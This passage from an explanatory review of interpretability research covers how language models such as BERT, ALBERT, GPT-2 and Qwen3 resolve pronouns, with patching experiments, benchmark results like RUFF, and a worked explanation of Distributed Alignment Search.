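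They tested the 144 attention heads of BERT-base on CoNLL-2012, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the expressions that refer to the same person or thing. For each expression with an antecedent, they checked whether the word a head attended to most belonged to one of that expression's antecedents. This table compares the accuracy of the best head, head 4 in layer 5, with that of three simple methods.

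| Method | All | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the nearest other expression | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Choose the nearest one with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Hand-written rules, including number and gender | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Head 4 in layer 5 | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

The head learned this without any training on coreference, and it does nearly as well as the rules. But the researchers cut the texts to 128 tokens, so the test doesn't include distant antecedents.

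The result also doesn't show that BERT uses the head to interpret pronouns. In the same study, the researchers found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates pieces of text, but they estimated that changing this attention would hardly affect the model's output. Attention to an antecedent might matter just as little. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, warns against treating pictures of attention as definitive evidence, partly because researchers often pick the best examples.

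Vig and colleagues intervened on attention in GPT-2, but stereotypes about nurses and farmers influenced which person the model chose in their sentences. To find out how a model uses the described events to choose between two people, researchers need sentences in which those events determine the answer.

### Paul, George and one changed word

Winograd sentences, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, come in pairs that differ by a word or short phrase. The difference changes whom the pronoun refers to:

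- "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful." (Paul)
- "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available." (George)

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used 200 such pairs to study the gap-filling (masked) models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers replaced "he" with a gap and compared the probabilities the models gave to "Paul" and "George" there.

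They scored the models in two ways. The strict score requires the model to prefer the right name in both sentences of a pair. The weak score only requires the changed word to shift the preference in the right direction. A model that ignores the changed word would get 0% on the strict score, and chance on the weak score is 50%.

| Model | Strict | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 11.0% | 59.5% |
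| RoBERTa large | 12.5% | 70.0% |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 51.0% | not measured |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3% | not measured |
| People | 94.1% | not measured |

The researchers focused on the largest ALBERT because it was the most accurate model whose internals they could examine. It has 12 layers with 64 heads each, but all the layers share the same weights, so head 8 is the same head in every layer, though it receives different input in each.

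They used activation patching, replacing one activation in the "successful" run with the one from the same layer and position in the "available" run. They also patched in the other direction and averaged the two effects.

The preference y is the probability of "Paul" divided by the probability of "George", and the effect is:

effect = log(y before ÷ y after)

Suppose "Paul" has a probability of 0.30 and "George" 0.10, so y is 3.0. If the replacement changes these to 0.12 and 0.24, y falls to 0.5, and the effect is log(6), or about 1.8. This equals the drop in the logit difference between the two names. A negative effect would mean that the original activation had shifted the odds toward the wrong name.

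The researchers first replaced the whole vector at one position at a time, covering the changed word, the two names, the gap and the remaining words. Then they replaced the output, value, query or key of individual heads.

### From the changed word to the two names

Yamakoshi and colleagues limited their main analysis to pairs that ALBERT got right on the strict score, both in the original form and in a grammatical control version. There were 58 such pairs, judging by the statistical tests.

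As expected, replacing the vector at "successful" in the early layers reversed the model's preference. The effect began to fade around layer 9; by then, the information had reached other positions. Replacing the vector at the gap had a significant effect from layer 6, at the remaining words from layer 7, and at the two names from layer 9.

Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and position. The researchers propose that the information travels roughly as follows:

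1. Heads 8 and 11 copy information from the changed word to other words in the sentence.
2. Heads 45 and 53 bring that information to the two names.
3. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the gap to one of the names, which determines the answer.

The evidence for the last step comes from replacing the names' key vectors, which affect how much attention each name attracts. By the last layer, information from "successful" has apparently made "Paul" attract more attention from the gap than "George" does.

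In one example sentence, ALBERT passed some of the information through a comma, much as GPT-2 small's tag-question circuit passes information through "is". But the researchers found no systematic effect at full stops, so ALBERT doesn't store the information at punctuation in general.

The order of these steps is less certain than the list suggests. Yamakoshi and colleagues say that the information reaches the rest of the sentence before it reaches the gap, but effects at the gap started one layer earlier. They also cite an effect of head 8 at the changed word in layer 10, after head 45 had affected the names in layer 8. Since ALBERT reuses every head in every layer, it may carry out several of these steps at the same time.

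The circuit's 23 heads are more than a third of the total, about twice the share in Wang and colleagues' circuit, though the researchers call their circuit relatively small. The number depends on the statistical threshold, and only 11 heads passed the strictest one. Testing more sentences might well add heads with small effects.

The study didn't measure the circuit's faithfulness, and Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one activation at a time can miss backup heads.

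### A version that grammar can solve

These results could describe how ALBERT resolves any pronoun, whether or not it has to understand the situation. The researchers therefore made a control version in which the verb is enough to give the answer:

- "They tried to call George but [gap] weren't [gap]."
- "They tried to call George but [gap] wasn't [gap]."

The second gap hides "successful" or "available". ALBERT preferred the right answer in both sentences for 88.5% of these pairs.

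In this version, most of the information went directly from the verb to the first gap, and from around layer 7, replacements at that gap had the largest effect. In the Winograd sentences, replacements at the names still had a larger effect in layer 11 than those at the gap. When a sentence contained both the grammatical cue and the meaningful word, replacements at the gap again had the largest effect, starting from the same layer as in the control. ALBERT seems to rely on the direct route when it is available.

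The two routes share some heads. In one example, head 8 moved information from the verb to the gap in the control version, but helped move information from "successful" through the comma in the Winograd version. Many heads had an effect in only one version at a given layer and position. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as highly exploratory and call the circuits "at least partially distinct".

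The difference between the routes may have little to do with understanding a situation. ALBERT can fill the gap before "weren't" just by recognising that "They" is grammatical there and "George" isn't, without working out whom a pronoun refers to. The verb is also right next to the gap, whereas the meaningful word is usually further away. A better control would keep the cue at the same distance from the gap and use two grammatical candidates.

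### Does ALBERT have a situation model?

In psychology, a situation model is a reader's representation of the events and relationships that a text describes or implies. For Paul's attempt to call George, it would include that Paul could succeed or fail and that George could be available or busy. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that ALBERT may construct a basic version of this representation and use it to decide which man the pronoun refers to.

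The longer route is consistent with that idea. "Successful" identifies Paul only in combination with "tried to call", and the experiments show that information from the changed word reaches other parts of the sentence before the model answers. But they don't show what the model represents there. A head could copy "successful" to the names without the model representing a phone call.

Some apparent understanding could come from word associations. If the choice is between "pie" and "boat", "The [gap] was tasty" favours "pie" whatever happened earlier in the sentence. To check for this, the researchers chose the candidate whose embedding was more similar to that of the changed word. This method got both sentences right in only 15.5% or 16.5% of the 200 pairs, depending on the measure of similarity, and in only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right.

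This makes it unlikely that ALBERT relies mainly on direct associations between the changed word and the candidates. But the check doesn't rule out associations that involve more of the sentence. For example, ALBERT may have learned that "successful" usually describes the subject of "tried". It could then choose Paul without representing anything else about the situation.

A second control doesn't exclude this explanation either. When the researchers swapped activations between sentences with synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", they found no significant effect. This shows that the main results don't come from replacing just any word. But synonyms have similar associations as well as similar meanings, so both explanations predict no effect here.

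Yamakoshi and colleagues leave open whether the circuit is evidence of a genuine situation model. They add that a very simple one might be enough for these sentences.

Behavioural tests of newer models have given mixed results. Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, gave five models stories in which "metal furniture" refers to a metal chair mentioned about 15 sentences earlier. People read such a phrase more slowly when the character has travelled further or more time has passed in the story, even if the number of sentences between the two mentions is the same.

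As predicted, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave the phrase the lowest probability when both the distance and the time were long. The other three models didn't show this pattern. People also have more trouble when the story mentions a similar object, such as a wooden desk, but none of the five models showed the full pattern expected from the human research. The study used only 19 stories for each of these tests, and it didn't test pronouns.

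Models can also do well on coreference tests without a general ability to track who did what. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) finds that current models do well on standard benchmarks but often fail after slight changes to the context that wouldn't confuse a person.

### Verbs that favour one person

A verb can suggest whom the next pronoun will refer to. People tend to continue "John scared Mary because" with something about John, and "John feared Mary because" with something about Mary. Linguists call this implicit causality, because the verb implies which person caused the event or feeling.

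In *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) tested whether GPT-2 has the same preferences. They combined 246 verbs with 14 pairs of nouns, such as "man" and "woman", in both orders, which gave 6,888 prompts like "The man scared the woman because". The two people always differ in gender, so the choice between "he" and "she" shows which person the model favours.

The researchers compared the model's preferences with scores from an earlier experiment with people. A score of 100 means every valid continuation was about the subject, and −100 means every one was about the object. GPT-2 usually favoured the same person as the participants did, and it matched them more closely on common verbs.

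But the relationship was weak. The human scores, the subject's gender and the interaction between them explained about 14% of the variance in GPT-2's preferences, or 23% when the analysis also allowed for differences between groups of prompts. The fitted effect of a verb's score on the log ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities was 0.003 per point, so moving from −100 to 100 would change the log ratio by only 0.6. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio itself would change by a factor of about 1.8.

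GPT-2 also performed at chance when the verb favoured the subject and the subject was female, as in "The woman scared the man because". A general preference for "he" could contribute to this but doesn't fully explain it, because GPT-2 did better than chance when the verb favoured a female object, where "she" was also the expected pronoun.

GPT-2 could choose the expected pronoun without giving a sensible reason for it. People rated how reasonable 1,000 of its continuations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 32% averaged 4 or more. One poorly rated example began "The woman surprised the man because he was wearing a black suit". Huynh and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 probably chooses pronouns using superficial patterns.

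In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind this preference in GPT-2 XL. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the pronoun choice to that activation, and summing over a set of prompts. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and measured the effect on prompts they hadn't used to select the neurons. Before these changes, the model's logit difference in favour of the expected pronoun was 0.60.

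| Neurons changed | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| 5 random neurons | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 50 random neurons | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A small group of neurons therefore has a large effect on the choice. But these neurons may only pass on a decision that the model made earlier, and have nothing to do with causality themselves. Testing them on prompts with one person, such as "Gary laughed because", would help show whether they are specific to choosing between two people.

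### Ambiguous pronouns in current models

These experiments use the model's predicted pronoun to infer which person it will mention next. This works only if the two people have different genders. After "John infuriated Bill", "he" could mean either man, so its probability combines both cases, and a logit difference between pronouns can't separate them.

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, gave models a sentence about two people, then asked about those people or had the models continue the text. In some items, the next sentence began with "He" or "She", and the model had to decide whom the pronoun referred to. In others, the model had to predict whom the next sentence would be about. People choose the subject of the first sentence more often when they see a pronoun, because speakers tend to use pronouns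 for subjects.

The results varied with the wording of the question. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to people on yes-or-no questions about whether the next sentence or the pronoun referred to the subject. The table shows how many percentage points more often people and the model chose the subject after verbs like "infuriated" than after verbs like "praised".

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
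| Predict whom the next sentence is about | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Interpret a given pronoun | 28.8 | 9.2 |

With some other prompts, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite effect when it had to predict the next person. *Correct-Detect* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern of answers whether a pronoun was clear or ambiguous, whereas people's answers were much less consistent when it was ambiguous. Both studies measure only the models' answers, which may partly reflect the question format.

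Recent causal studies of left-to-right models cover related tasks. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.2 and two multilingual models on prompts like "Mary lied because". Altering the residual stream along a single direction, at the name in earlier layers or at "because" in later ones, could change the pronoun the model predicted. But each prompt contains only one name, so the model never has to choose between two people.

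Dang and colleagues identify attention heads in Qwen3 that link mentions of the same person, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examines passages that state which pronoun a person uses. Neither traces how a word like "successful" changes the interpretation of an earlier pronoun. Causal evidence on that question appears to come only from masked models such as ALBERT and RoBERTa. The largest version of RoBERTa gave results broadly similar to ALBERT's, but smaller models didn't show the same pattern.

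The route in ALBERT can't work the same way in GPT or Llama, because their vectors at "Paul", "George" and "he" can't contain anything from the later word "successful". A left-to-right model would have to combine the names, the verb and "successful" at "successful" or a later word, perhaps only when it has to answer a question such as "Who wasn't successful?" Researchers could test this by adding the question to both Winograd sentences and patching activations from "successful" onwards.

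## How does a model choose between a singular pronoun and "them" for a group?

In the Winograd sentences, "he" means either Paul or George. A pronoun can also refer to two people at once, as "them" does in "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at them". Neither "Mary" nor "sister" is plural, so the model has to combine the two to get a plural. "Her" would also be correct if John waved at only one of them.

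Dang and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind this choice, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. Their main contrasting prompt is "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at". People don't usually wave at bikes, so the expected pronoun is "her" rather than "them".

### What makes two people a group?

The researchers first tested which phrases lead to a plural pronoun. For each of 349 prompts, they subtracted the probability of the singular pronoun from that of the plural one, then fitted a regression to the differences. The values below are sums of the regression's coefficients, and a positive value means that "them" is more likely than the singular pronoun. The researchers don't say which language model these coefficients come from.

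| Second person or thing | "Mary and ..." | "Mary with ..." |
|---|---|---|
| "Emma" | 0.42 | −0.40 |
| "David" | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| "her sister" | 0.22 | −0.52 |
| "her brother" | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| "her bike" | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Both the linking word and the similarity of the two members have large effects on the choice of pronoun. After "and", it made no significant difference whether the two people had the same gender.

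People show similar preferences. In *The Effect of Referring Expression on Antecedent-Grouping Choice in Plural Reference Resolution* (Çokal and Sturt, 2017), participants continued short texts. They wrote "they" most often after "John and Mary were painting the flat", less often after "John was painting the flat with Mary", and least often after "John was painting the flat for Mary". The word "and" therefore encourages a plural pronoun more than "with" does, even when both describe the same shared activity.

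That experiment comes from *Constraints on the formation of plural reference objects* (Moxey, Sanford and colleagues, 2004), which also found that people produce fewer plural continuations when one character has a name and the other only a role description. This might explain why "Mary and her sister" scores lower than "Mary and Emma". Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to similarity in kind, but both pairs consist of two people.

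Similarity also matters when both members are people. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentences about two people with similar roles, such as "The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant", or different roles, such as "The waiter and the customer were in the restaurant". Qwen2.5-7B gave "they" an average probability of 0.151 for similar roles and 0.075 for different roles. The other two models showed the same pattern.

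In that experiment, "they" remained more likely than "he" or "she" even after "The waiter was in the restaurant with the waitress". The much stronger effect of "with" in the table may come from the sentence structure. In "John saw Mary with her sister", "with her sister" can describe Mary, so "her" is a natural word to follow "with".

### Measuring the change in "them"

For the patching experiments, Dang and colleagues generated 300 prompts like the one about Mary's sister and 300 like the one about her bike. All had the same number of tokens, so the positions matched. From the sister prompts, they kept only those for which the model predicted the plural pronoun. They then inserted activations from the bike run into the sister run and measured the percentage change in the probability of "them":

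M = 100 × (probability after patching − original probability) ÷ original probability

If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30, M is −25%. A strongly negative value means the original activation is necessary for predicting "them". The patches don't test whether it is sufficient.

M also depends on the initial probability of "them". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same change in a logit can shift a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For example, lowering the logit of "them" by 0.5 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.38, so M is about −24%. The same change reduces a probability of 0.90 to 0.85, so M is about −6%. Like the value patching scores for the biographies, M doesn't show which other word became more likely.

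### Three groups of heads

Dang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching on the attention heads of one layer at a time, and found that only those in layer 23 directly affected "them". They then patched individual heads throughout the model. Only patches at the changed word and at the last token, "at", had considerable effects. They sorted the important heads into three groups. The notation L13H6 means head 6 in layer 13.

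| Group | Main heads | Attention pattern | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun interpretation | L13H6 | From "he" to "John", and from "her" to "Mary" | Link mentions of the same person |
| Plurality formation | L17H9 | From "at" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" | Identify the group |
| Pronoun selection | L23H12 and L23H13 | From "at" to "Mary" and "sister" | Find the antecedents and choose the pronoun |

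L13H6 resembles the coreference heads that earlier work found in BERT. When the researchers added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head attended from that word to the whole phrase, most strongly to "and" and "sister". Patching this head had an effect of around 25%.

The attention of L17H9 covers all of "Mary and her sister", but stops at "her" in "Mary and her bike". In "Mary with her sister", it goes to "Mary" and "with", and almost none goes to "sister". These patterns match the preferences in the regression. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) also describes heads that attend strongly to "and" when the model has to choose a verb form for a subject with two parts.

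The selection heads attend to both "Mary" and "sister" when "them" is the expected pronoun, with more attention on "sister". In the bike prompt, L23H12 attends mainly to "Mary". The more a selection head attended to the second noun relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13. But these figures combine the sister and bike prompts. Attention and pronoun choice both differ between the two sets, so the correlation could be high even if attention did not predict pronoun choice within either set.

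### Why patching the query makes no difference

An attention head copies mostly from the positions whose keys best match its query. To find out what carries the difference between the sister and bike prompts, Dang and colleagues patched the selection heads' queries, keys and values separately:

- Replacing the query at "at" had no effect on "them".
- Replacing the key at "sister" with the one from "bike" strongly reduced the probability of "them".
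- Replacing the value at "sister" also strongly reduced it.

The selection heads therefore seem to look for the same thing in both prompts, perhaps any person that the pronoun could refer to, but they find different information at the second noun. The key affects how much attention "sister" attracts, and the value affects what the heads copy from it. This suggests that much of the computation that determines whether the model chooses "her" or "them" happens at the second noun, before the selection heads read from it.

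The second noun is a sensible place for this because Qwen3 reads from left to right and can't combine "Mary", "and" and "her sister" any earlier. That would also explain why the selection heads attend more to "sister" than to "Mary".

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" works differently. Earlier heads change the queries of the heads that copy the name, which steers the copying heads' attention away from "John". The vector at "Mary" probably contains little information about the task because the name comes early in the sentence.

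The query result needs one more check. Qwen3-1.7B has 16 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so each set serves two heads. If neighbouring heads share a set, as is usual in this design, L23H12 and L23H13 use the same one. Patching the key or value then changes both heads, whereas patching one head's query changes only that head, and the other can compensate. Patching both queries together would rule out this compensation.

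The patches also don't show that the vector at "sister" represents a group. Its key and value would differ from those at "bike" even if they encoded only that a sister is a person.

### Do the heads do what their names suggest?

Patching shows that the heads matter, but the evidence for their proposed roles comes mostly from attention patterns. For L17H9, the two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. Dang and colleagues found that this head strongly affects the value that the selection heads read at "sister". But the attention pattern that gave the head its name occurs at the word "at", later in the prompt. What the head writes there can't change a vector at "sister", because information moves only from left to right. It could still affect the selection heads' queries, but patching those queries had no effect.

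L17H9 must therefore influence that value through what it writes at "sister". Its attention from "sister" to "Mary" and "and" would be better evidence that the head forms a group.

There is a similar problem with L13H6. The sister and bike prompts are identical before the word that changes, so the head's output at "her" is the same in both, and patching it there does nothing. The only patches with considerable effects were at the changed word and the last token, neither of which is a pronoun. The 25% effect shows that the head contributes to the choice of "them", but not that it does so by linking pronouns to their antecedents.

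Research on verbs shows that attention patterns can be misleading. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They forced these heads to attend only to "window" in sentences such as "The woman by the window is". They then scored the model's next-word predictions from 0 (as if the window were the subject) to 1 (as if the woman were).

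The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. On this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than from redirecting four random heads, but a second measure, based on all possible next words, did show a difference. A similar experiment could force heads L23H12 and L23H13 to attend only to "Mary" and test whether the model then predicts "her" instead of "them".

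Wang and colleagues also tested directly what their name-copying heads write. They took the vector at a name, applied the weights that determine what the head copies, and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An equivalent test for the selection heads would check whether the vector at "sister" produces a high logit for "them" and the vector at "bike" doesn't.

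Dang and colleagues don't report the circuit's faithfulness. They say they focused on what each component does rather than on extracting a complete circuit, and that the circuit may not be specific to coreference.

They did find comparable heads in other models. Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and heads as Qwen3-1.7B, shows all three groups. For GPT-2 medium, they show formation and selection heads but no interpretation head. The patterns in Qwen3-1.7B also held for a second template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at". These results make it less likely that the patterns are specific to one model or wording, but they don't establish what the heads do.

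### Is the difference about groups or about bikes?

Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes the pair a less natural group, but it also introduces something that people don't wave at. The researchers chose verbs that don't suit objects, such as "nodded at" and "laughed at", to make "them" unsuitable. A model could therefore avoid "them" just because people don't wave at bikes, without using any information about whether Mary and her bike form a group.

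A verb such as "photographed" would help separate these explanations, because John could photograph both Mary and her bike. If the same heads still distinguished "sister" from "bike", the reason couldn't be that the verb requires a person. Replacing "and" with "or" would keep both people in the sentence but make a plural pronoun less natural.

Replacing "and" with "with" already controls for animacy, since Mary's sister is a person in both prompts. L17H9 attends to "sister" after "and" but hardly at all after "with", which is some of the best evidence that the circuit responds to more than animacy. But this evidence is again an attention pattern, and the replacement changes the grammar as well as the grouping.

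The role of the MLPs is also unclear. Dang and colleagues found that patching a late MLP strongly affects the probability of "them", but they didn't investigate why. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for choosing verb forms in Pythia-1b, in which a single attention head carries information about whether the subject is plural and MLP neurons then promote or suppress particular verb forms. Late MLPs in Qwen3 might similarly turn a plural signal into a higher score for "them".

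The plural signal may not have an equally strong singular counterpart. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. In Pythia-70m, they found that features for plural nouns and verbs controlled the choice between "is" and "are" more effectively than singular ones did. They suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, and they found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. If pronouns work the same way, inserting the activation from "sister" into the bike prompt should produce "them", and removing it should be enough to bring back "her".

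### Other kinds of group

All the patching prompts name two members in one phrase. People also understand "they" when the members are named apart, as after "John came to the store with Mary", and can choose between overlapping groups. After "The table was next to the chair and the bookshelf", an example from Çokal and Sturt, "they" could mean all three items or just the last two. In their experiments, people preferred the smaller group for "they" and the larger one for "these". A head that only attends to phrases joined by "and" would find the chair and the bookshelf, but not the group of three.

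A singular pronoun can also refer to two things that have been joined. After "The engineer attached the engine to the goods wagon and sent", "it" can refer to the resulting train. People use "it" more often after "attached" than after "detached", but the models in Dang and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed the opposite pattern. Qwen2.5-7B gave "it" a probability of 0.363 after "attached" and 0.507 after "detached". The probability of "them" was about 0.01 or below in both cases.

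When the researchers added "the" to the end of the prompt, so that the model had to name an object, it did favour words like "train" more after "attached" (0.191) than after "detached" (0.045). So the model seems to have some information about the combined object that its choice of pronoun doesn't reflect.

The circuit also can't be assumed to explain singular "they", which doesn't require the model to form a group.

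## Why do models use the wrong pronoun when a second person is mentioned?

When a passage mentions two people who use different pronouns, a model has to keep track of which pronoun belongs to whom. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, call this ability pronoun fidelity. They test it with RUFF, a dataset of over 5 million short passages like this one:

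| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." | Introduces the technician and their pronoun |
| "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply." | Distracts with a second person and another pronoun |
| "The technician said that [gap] had completed the repair." | Requires the technician's pronoun, "they" |

The passages cover 60 occupations and contain up to five distracting sentences. They use "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", a neopronoun (a recently coined alternative to the traditional pronouns). Gautam and colleagues put each pronoun into the gap and counted the one that gave the text the highest probability as the model's answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two people who tried 600 of the passages each got 99.8% right.

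The researchers tested 37 versions of models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. Without a distracting sentence about another person, models were most accurate on "he", then "she", and less accurate on "they" and "xe". Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

Left-to-right models got steadily worse as the researchers added more sentences about the second person. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time. Masked models such as BERT did worst with one distracting sentence and partly recovered as more were added. The best still reached 87% with five. Gautam and colleagues suggest that masked models can relate the two mentions of the technician more closely because they read in both directions, while training on next-word prediction may lead left-to-right models to favour recent words. That would fit GPT-2's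 reliance on the last of several cues about one person.

In most wrong answers, the model either repeated the second person's pronoun or returned to the pronoun it preferred for the occupation when it saw the last sentence alone. These two kinds made up 74% to 93% of the errors that the researchers could classify. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found that models also tend to repeat the second person's pronoun in German, where the noun itself usually indicates gender.

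In RUFF, the first pronoun in the passage is always the right answer, as Gautam and colleagues point out. A model could therefore get every passage right by copying that pronoun, without connecting it to the technician. This weakness also affects later work based on RUFF.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. About three quarters of this training data was mathematics, code and logic.

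The additional training improved results on all six datasets in the study, including RUFF with one distracting sentence. The average relative gain was 31%, which would take a model from 40% to about 52%. Even so, on the datasets that allowed this comparison, most models did only slightly better than choosing at random between the right answer and the distractor.

Much of the gain may have come from learning to follow instructions. Five of the six original models had no such training, and some of their answers weren't pronouns at all. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had been trained to follow instructions, and its reasoning version did worse than the original on RUFF passages about one person. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did.

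All these models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do on RUFF.

### Singular "they" and neopronouns

Rarer pronouns aren't always harder for models. On RUFF passages about one person, the larger version of BERT got 78% right for "xe" but 60% for "they". Left-to-right models with at least 6.7 billion parameters also did better on "xe", and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 96%. Most smaller left-to-right models did poorly on it.

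*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports a different order. Most models did best on "he" and "she", followed by "they", then "xe", "ze" and "ey", and then rarer forms such as "thon". The models often replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she". The tests may explain the difference. RUFF gives the model four options, one of which has just appeared in the passage, so the model can answer correctly by copying it.

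Newer models are better at the more familiar pronouns. In an earlier test called MISGENDERED, models were given a person's pronouns and had to supply the right form. They got 75.9% right for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on an extended version. These models did notably better on "he", "she" and "they", but their results for neopronouns were inconsistent. Both tests mention only one person at a time.

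Neopronouns cause problems even when a model reasons about them explicitly. Gautam found that some models treated them as typos. One model correctly identified a man's pronouns as "co/co/cos" but interpreted "co" as meaning a couple, though it still gave the right answer. Another worked out the object form of "ae/aer/aer" by comparing it with "him" and "them".

### One prompt, three predictions

None of these results show what happens inside a model when it gets a pronoun wrong. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues test three possible mechanisms, which make different predictions for the technician prompt:

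- **Binding:** The model has stored the technician and "they" as a pair and retrieves the pair when the technician appears again. It predicts "they".
- **Recency:** The model repeats the last pronoun it has seen. It predicts "she".
- **Stereotype:** The model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, whatever the passage says. It predicts "he".

The researchers presented the passages as multiple-choice questions with "he", "she" and "they" in random order. They left out "xe" because models usually split it into several tokens, and they used at most one sentence about a second person. This table gives the accuracy of the ten models they tested, all of which had been trained to follow instructions:

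| Model | One person | Two people | Two people, answer "he" | Answer "she" | Answer "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85.4% | 51.6% | 41.7% | 45.8% | 67.7% |
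| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |

Every model did worse when a second person was mentioned, by between 7.8 percentage points (OLMo-13B) and 41.6 (Llama-70B). The models also differed in which pronouns they got right. Llama-8B was almost always right when the answer was "they" and usually wrong otherwise, while OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B almost never got "they" right.

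A correct "they" may not show that the model retained the technician's pronoun. Once the passage mentions a customer, "they had completed the repair" could also mean that the technician and customer did it together. This plural reading might contribute to Llama-8B's 97.0%.

The researchers use "stereotype" broadly, to mean whichever pronoun a model preferred for an occupation when given only the last sentence. For a technician, eight of the ten models preferred "he", OLMo-7B preferred "she" and Llama-70B preferred "they". OLMo-1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, and Qwen-7B preferred it for all except nurse, so the stereotype mechanism in these two models is little more than a general preference for "he".

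### How Boundless Distributed Alignment Search works

To look for the three mechanisms, Trinley and colleagues needed to replace only part of a residual stream vector, because replacing the whole vector would also transfer everything else it contains. But a property such as the technician's pronoun may be spread across many of the vector's numbers, so researchers can't isolate it by picking out a few of them.

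Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) deals with this by learning a new set of coordinates for the vector:

1. Run the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and save the vector at the same position and layer in each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix, which expresses them in new coordinates without losing any information.
3. Replace some of the base vector's new coordinates with those of the source vector.
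4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the model finish.
5. Compare the model's pronoun with the one that the proposed mechanism predicts. Adjust the rotation to make them match more often, and repeat with other pairs of prompts.

Suppose the base vector is (2, 1) and the source vector is (−2.6, −1.8). In new coordinates along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), they become (2, −1) and (−3, 1). If only the first coordinate contains the pronoun, the researcher replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's to get (−3, −1), then rotates back to get (−1, −3). Transferring only the pronoun therefore changes both numbers in the original base vector.

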